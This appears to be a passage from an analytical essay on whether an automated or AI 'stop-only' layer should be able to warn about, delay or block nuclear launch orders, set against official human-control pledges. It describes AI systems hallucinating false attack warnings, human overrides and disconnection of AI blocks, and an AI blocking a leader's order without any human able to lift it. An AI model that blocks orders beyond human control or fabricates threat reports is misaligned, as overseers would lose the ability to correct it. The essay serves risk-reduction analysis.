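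People and AI also seem to make different mistakes. Across 19 types of task, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy, so the models tended to do better on tasks people found harder. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled more with counting objects. This is only rough evidence, because the people and the models answered partly different sets of questions. Still, an officer and an AI may catch more of each other's errors than two AIs would, provided the officer keeps looking for problems when the AI reports none.

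Much of this benefit is available without letting the AI block anything. Adelard notes that a high failure rate can be acceptable when an AI searches for an answer and conventional software can check what it finds. In a nuclear monitor, the AI might flag that incoming data resembled an old exercise, and a simple program would then compare the data with the recording of that exercise and block the order only if they matched. The risk of a wrongful block would depend mainly on the simple program, which engineers could verify. If the AI found nothing, the order would proceed as it would have without the AI.

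An AI monitor works only if a simple program can confirm the false alarms it flags. If the AI flags a warning as a training tape, a program can check whether the data exactly match the tape. A reflection of sunlight is less clear-cut. A program could calculate whether the sun, clouds and satellite were in the right positions to produce one, but this would not rule out missiles, so someone would still have to judge whether the attack was real.

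## What has been proposed for nuclear command, and how would it work?

The published proposals closest to a stop-only layer would mainly stop AI systems from helping to cause nuclear use without human approval. If a president ordered a launch because of a false warning, most of these proposals would let the order through. A layer that could stop that order would be a check on the president, which is harder to reconcile with official promises and leaders' interests.

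### Firebreaks

Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he asks nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. In a speech that July, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, he added that the firebreaks would be fail-safe and would block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation "without human approval".

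In Kimball's two examples, AI that helps to analyse early-warning data would have no physical connection to launch authority, and nobody would use AI to select targets for war plans or to choose new targets once a nuclear war had begun. The physical separation is a stop-only device and, like a reactor's trip breaker, would be hard to turn into anything else, whereas the ban on AI targeting is a rule for people to follow.

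A firebreak would stop a launch command that an AI program sent because of a fault, but it would let through a president's order based on an AI's false report of an attack, because a person had approved it. A firebreak could also cover conventional attacks. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that support both conventional and nuclear forces. The side that lost them might fear a nuclear strike. A firebreak could hold such an attack until a person approved it.

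That broader version would be hard to build. A device can recognise a launch command, but nobody can list in advance every conventional attack that might lead a rival to use nuclear weapons. Engineers could probably build it only for a short list of targets, such as warning satellites and command bunkers.

Few governments seem to want the AI launch that a firebreak would prevent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* advises against using AI for automated retaliation, and Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to delegate that decision, and that AI is instead making people more likely to start a nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

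Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has a similar worry. In his *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he argued that the most serious risks may come from AI shaping what commanders believe and speeding up their decisions. A firebreak is still worth having to guard against a bad connection or a software fault, but it would not protect against a commander being misled by AI.

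The Arms Control Association is working on more specific options with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, the partners will write a menu of policies, test them in tabletop exercises set in the United States, and then ask experts on other nuclear states whether the policies would work there. As of early December 2026, no finished menu appears to be public, so "firebreak" does not yet refer to a design engineers could test. In a November 2026 article for the Arms Control Association, Darryl Scarborough also treats operational safeguards as something states have yet to agree on.

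### Fail-safe reviews

Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes a fail-safe review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. A review would not itself stop nuclear use, but it could reveal where a stop-only layer is needed or where an existing one is weak. An independent reviewer might, for example, have objected earlier to the Minuteman panels that let crews enable their own missiles.

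Williams argues that AI undermines earlier reviews' assumptions that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. The people who build advanced AI also generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI. This is a good argument for reviewing more often, since these systems used to stay the same for decades, but a commercial model may change several times between reviews.

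### A limit on accidental launches

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose borrowing a method from reactor regulation. Early reactor rules prescribed particular safety equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later made more use of performance-based rules, which set a result and let the operator choose how to achieve it. The commission illustrates this with a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically. By 1986 the commission had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

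Saltini and Pan suggest that nuclear-armed states agree on a similar limit for accidental launches, for example one in 10 million a year. Each state would then use event trees to estimate whether its own system met the limit. An event tree starts with something going wrong and multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails to correct it. Their example starts with an AI that "hallucinates" threat data, meaning that it reports something that is not there. With invented figures, the calculation could go like this:

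1. The AI reports missiles that do not exist once every ten years.
2. Other automatic systems fail to correct the data one time in 100.
3. Operators who check the original sensor data miss the error one time in 100.
4. The leader orders a launch on the strength of the false report one time in 100.

The result is one accidental launch in 10 million years. This fault alone would use up the whole limit, which also has to cover every other cause. The figures also have to allow for one failure making the next more likely. If false data that misled the automatic systems also misled operators one time in five, the risk would be 20 times the limit.

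No operating record could confirm such an estimate. No accidental nuclear launch is known to have occurred in the 81 years since 1945, but that record rules out only rates above about 3.7% a year. Simulation cannot provide the missing evidence either, according to Shanahan's 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, because no current model can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

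Saltini and Pan accept much of this. They acknowledge that the method deals poorly with human and organisational failures, and they would keep several layers of defence however low the estimated risk. States might even find that they cannot estimate the risk with confidence, or that the lowest achievable risk is still too high. Saltini and Pan think the attempt would be worthwhile even then, because it would show that promising human control is not enough.

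Saltini and Pan's limit covers accidental launches but not valid orders that fail to get through. This gap matters more for a stop-only layer, which could meet the limit by blocking every order. Black-Box Simplex needed its second theorem for the same reason. A usable nuclear standard would need a second limit, perhaps that the layer may stop no more than one valid order in 1,000. The event trees could cover such failures too. Saltini and Pan warn that operators who distrust an AI may hesitate when speed matters.

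### Lin's six conditions

Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI in the nuclear enterprise less risky:

- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Businesses are developing something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- There is a clear right answer to judge it against.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- People have an independent way to correct its worst failures.

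AI that predicts when parts will need replacing meets most of these conditions. An AI that judged launch orders during an attack would fail at least three, because mistakes would be catastrophic, time would be short, and the right answer might be unclear. Its designers would have to rely heavily on the last two.

If an AI can block orders, working without it means that officers can disconnect it and send orders along the usual route. They would also need to practise doing so. Disconnecting the AI protects against faults in it but also bypasses the block, so designers would have to decide who may do it and how quickly.

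Lin's example of independent correction is a safeguard that could detect an accidental missile launch and disable the missile without relying on the AI that caused the launch. American operational missiles have no such safeguard. Lin doesn't suggest that an AI should control launches. The equivalent for a false stop, where the AI wrongly blocks a launch, is an override that bypasses the AI. The person using it would also need evidence that didn't come from the AI.

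Lin does not combine the six conditions into a score, because they measure different kinds of risk. He advises only that the more conditions a use meets, the more sense it makes.

### Checks that leaders accept

Torges (2026) sorts the safeguards nuclear states have developed into three types and uses them as models for controlling military AI in *Single points of failure in military AI command*. Integrity of command makes sure that forces act only on genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force one hacked or faulty part can reach. Soundness of command checks the orders themselves, by requiring more than one party's agreement to commit the force or by letting subordinates refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

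Torges argues that leaders have good reason to accept integrity and containment, since both protect their control. They often resist soundness of command, which constrains them and usually requires their agreement. American practice fits this fairly well. Coded locks and the Minuteman's two-crew vote constrain subordinates, but a president needs nobody's consent to order a launch.

The leaders who would have to approve these safeguards would therefore offer some support for a layer that rejected forged orders, and for separate blocks that kept one hacked part from disabling or launching the whole force. They would give the least support to a layer that stopped a president's own mistaken order.

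A layer that checks warning data falls in between. It could delay the president's order, but it would also protect the president from false warnings caused by a faulty satellite or a hacker. Supporters could present it as protection, and a president might well accept the delay if they could end it alone. But a president who believed the warning would end the delay.

Torges also points out that human subordinates can question a reckless order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it, and that automation removes this safeguard. This is another reason not to let a stop-only layer replace people in the chain of command.

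### Do official promises allow a machine to block an order?

Since 2022, American policy has been to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The policy therefore covers stopping nuclear use as well as starting it. The United States repeated the commitment almost word for word in a 2026 report to the review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty.

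A machine that halted a launch halfway through would be ending nuclear use without a human decision, which the promise seems to exclude. A machine that blocked a launch before the first missile left would not be ending nuclear use, since none would have begun, but it would prevent people from carrying out a decision to initiate it, which the promise also covers.

One could reply that a device that only prevents an action carries out no decision. Existing devices partly support this, since strong links and coded locks can disable a weapon after a wrong input without human approval. The promise therefore cannot sensibly forbid every automatic block. On the most plausible reading, a machine may check whether an order is genuine, but a person must take part in any judgment about whether to carry it out. That reading would probably permit a block with a human override but not one without.

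Lin and Kimball have collected similar statements by other governments. Most of these statements leave little room for stopping a genuine order with a block that nobody can lift.

| Source | Wording | Would it allow a block that nobody can lift? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2022 | "human political control" of its weapons "at all times" | Probably not |
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Probably not |
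| China and the United States, 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Perhaps, because people would still make the decision |
| US law, 2024 | AI must not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Unclear, because people would still act but the machine could defeat their action |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | AI must not "autonomously initiate" decisions on nuclear use, and people must keep control and oversight | Probably not, though it would allow one under human control |
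| Russia, 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" | Probably not |

The UN resolution comes closest to asymmetric automation. It urges states, but doesn't require them, to adopt policies that specifically forbid AI from initiating decisions, and it doesn't mention AI stopping them. The American law is a statement of policy in the defence authorization act for 2025. Kimball considers national policies and executive orders too easy to change.

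Current American policy also stresses obedience to commanders. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster and to revise its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command. An AI that refused a president's order would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

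None of these promises ensures that the person in the loop can judge the order well. Lin describes a chain in which AI processes the sensor data, assesses the attack and sends the leader a confident recommendation. The leader still makes the decision, but has only the information the AI supplied.

The word "terminate" also matters for design, because a stop-only layer should pass every order to stop immediately. If the layer held every message for ten minutes, it would also delay a president's cancellation, and the missiles might launch before the cancellation arrived.

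### Four designs

Suppose satellites report missiles 15 minutes from landing, and the president immediately orders the launch of the silo missiles. The layer flags the order because radar has not confirmed the attack. In the false case, a satellite is faulty, and after eight minutes the radar operators will be certain that no missiles are coming. In the valid case, the attack is real, and the radar data are missing because a communications link has failed.

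With a warning-only design, the president and the officers relaying the order learn that radar has not confirmed the attack, but the order goes ahead. If the alarm is false, the warning helps only if somebody changes their mind before the missiles launch, which could happen within a few minutes. If the attack is real, they may hesitate too long.

A ten-minute delay would hold the launch order until after the radar result. If the warning were false, the president would have two minutes to cancel the order. If it were real, the missiles would launch less than five minutes before the attack landed, and a 15-minute delay would let the attack destroy them before launch.

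If a second person must lift the block, that person could see the clear radar picture in the false case and leave the block in place. In the valid case, that person would have to be alive, within reach and willing to lift the block without radar data. If nobody can lift the block, no missile is launched in either case.

To compare the designs over many orders, take the example layer from the break-even calculation, which flags 90% of invalid orders and 1% of valid ones. How people respond is guesswork, but suppose they do as follows:

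- Of the invalid orders that the layer flags, people cancel 50% after a warning and 70% during a delay, and a second person leaves 80% blocked.
- Of the valid orders that it flags, people cancel 20% after a warning and 10% during a delay, and a second person fails to release 30%.

| Design | Invalid orders carried out, per 1,000 | Valid orders stopped for good, per 10,000 | Valid orders delayed, per 10,000 |
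|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 550 | 20 | 0 |
| Timed delay | 370 | 10 | 90 |
| Block with a second person's override | 280 | 30 | 70 |
| Block without override | 100 | 100 | 0 |

For a force that can safely wait, the timed delay is better than a warning on both counts. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the delay is the best of the four designs when fewer than about 2.2% of orders are invalid. The override is best between 2.2% and 3.7%, and the block without override is best above that.

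If an attack would destroy missiles during the wait, as it could with missiles in silos, a delayed order can't be carried out. The delay and the override would then each lose 100 valid orders in 10,000, as many as the block without override, while letting more invalid orders through. Such a force should therefore choose between a warning and a block without override, and the warning is better if fewer than about 1.75% of orders are invalid.

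These figures apply only to random mistakes by the layer. An enemy who could make the layer flag an order wrongly would gain most if the flag caused a block that nobody could lift, and least if it caused only a warning.

Another option is a timer that delays every order. It needs no AI and no judgment about whether an attack is real, so engineers could verify it thoroughly. But it would also delay all 10,000 valid orders, so it suits only forces that can survive an attack during the delay. The idea fits the Rome Declaration of 2026, an appeal by Nobel laureates and other experts. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* describes the appeal as asking for longer decision times as well as meaningful human control.

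### Objections to any AI in the decision

Some critics would reject all the designs that use AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, writes that most world leaders and experts agree that "the AI finger should be nowhere near the nuclear button". Shanahan thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations.

Even if a layer could only stop a launch, its software would sit on the route that launch orders take, and each connection would give an attacker another way in. It would also influence people even if it could only warn them. At a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists (2025) described, some participants were concerned about AI in any role related to nuclear decisions, including decision support. Presenters worried less about AI outputs that people could check without time pressure. A layer that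 judges launch orders in a crisis would clearly not meet that condition.

A warning-only design might also be less useful than it looks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (2026) objects that decision support can become a rubber stamp, and considers how an officer like Stanislav Petrov would have coped with many confident alerts. If other AI systems were confidently reporting an attack, an officer could easily overlook one program that flagged the reports as doubtful.

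These objections are strong against an AI that judges whether an attack is real, a system nobody knows how to test properly. They are weak against a timer or a conventional program that checks codes. Most of the objections also don't apply to an AI that looks for faulty sensors in peacetime, when engineers have days to check its findings.

### Objections from deterrence

Other critics would object to the block itself, with or without AI, because it could weaken deterrence. Kimball, who rejects nuclear deterrence as a basis for security, notes that deterrence depends on belief in a state's resolve as well as on its weapons. A machine that might block the order would weaken that belief even if no one doubted the leader's resolve.

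Governments seem to be moving away from restraint. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that France plans a larger arsenal. A senior Pentagon official, Elbridge Colby, wants limited nuclear options to help manage escalation in a conventional war. Such options would create a further problem for a layer that checks orders against warning data. An order for a limited strike might come when nobody had reported a missile attack, so the layer would have nothing to check it against. It would have to allow all such orders or block them all.

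People who prioritize deterrence may still support some uses of AI. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* suggests using it to model how China might react to American strike options. Such AI advises planners but leaves them free to act, so support for it does not imply support for automation that can block nuclear use.

States could try to share the disadvantage by adopting blocks together, but they would struggle to verify each other's compliance. Lin considers limits on AI in nuclear command fundamentally unverifiable, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a determined state could disguise that code. A state that announced a block might therefore weaken its own threat without being able to confirm that its rival had adopted one too.

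Kimball would pair firebreaks with a move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would answer part of the objection, but only for states whose weapons could survive an attack.
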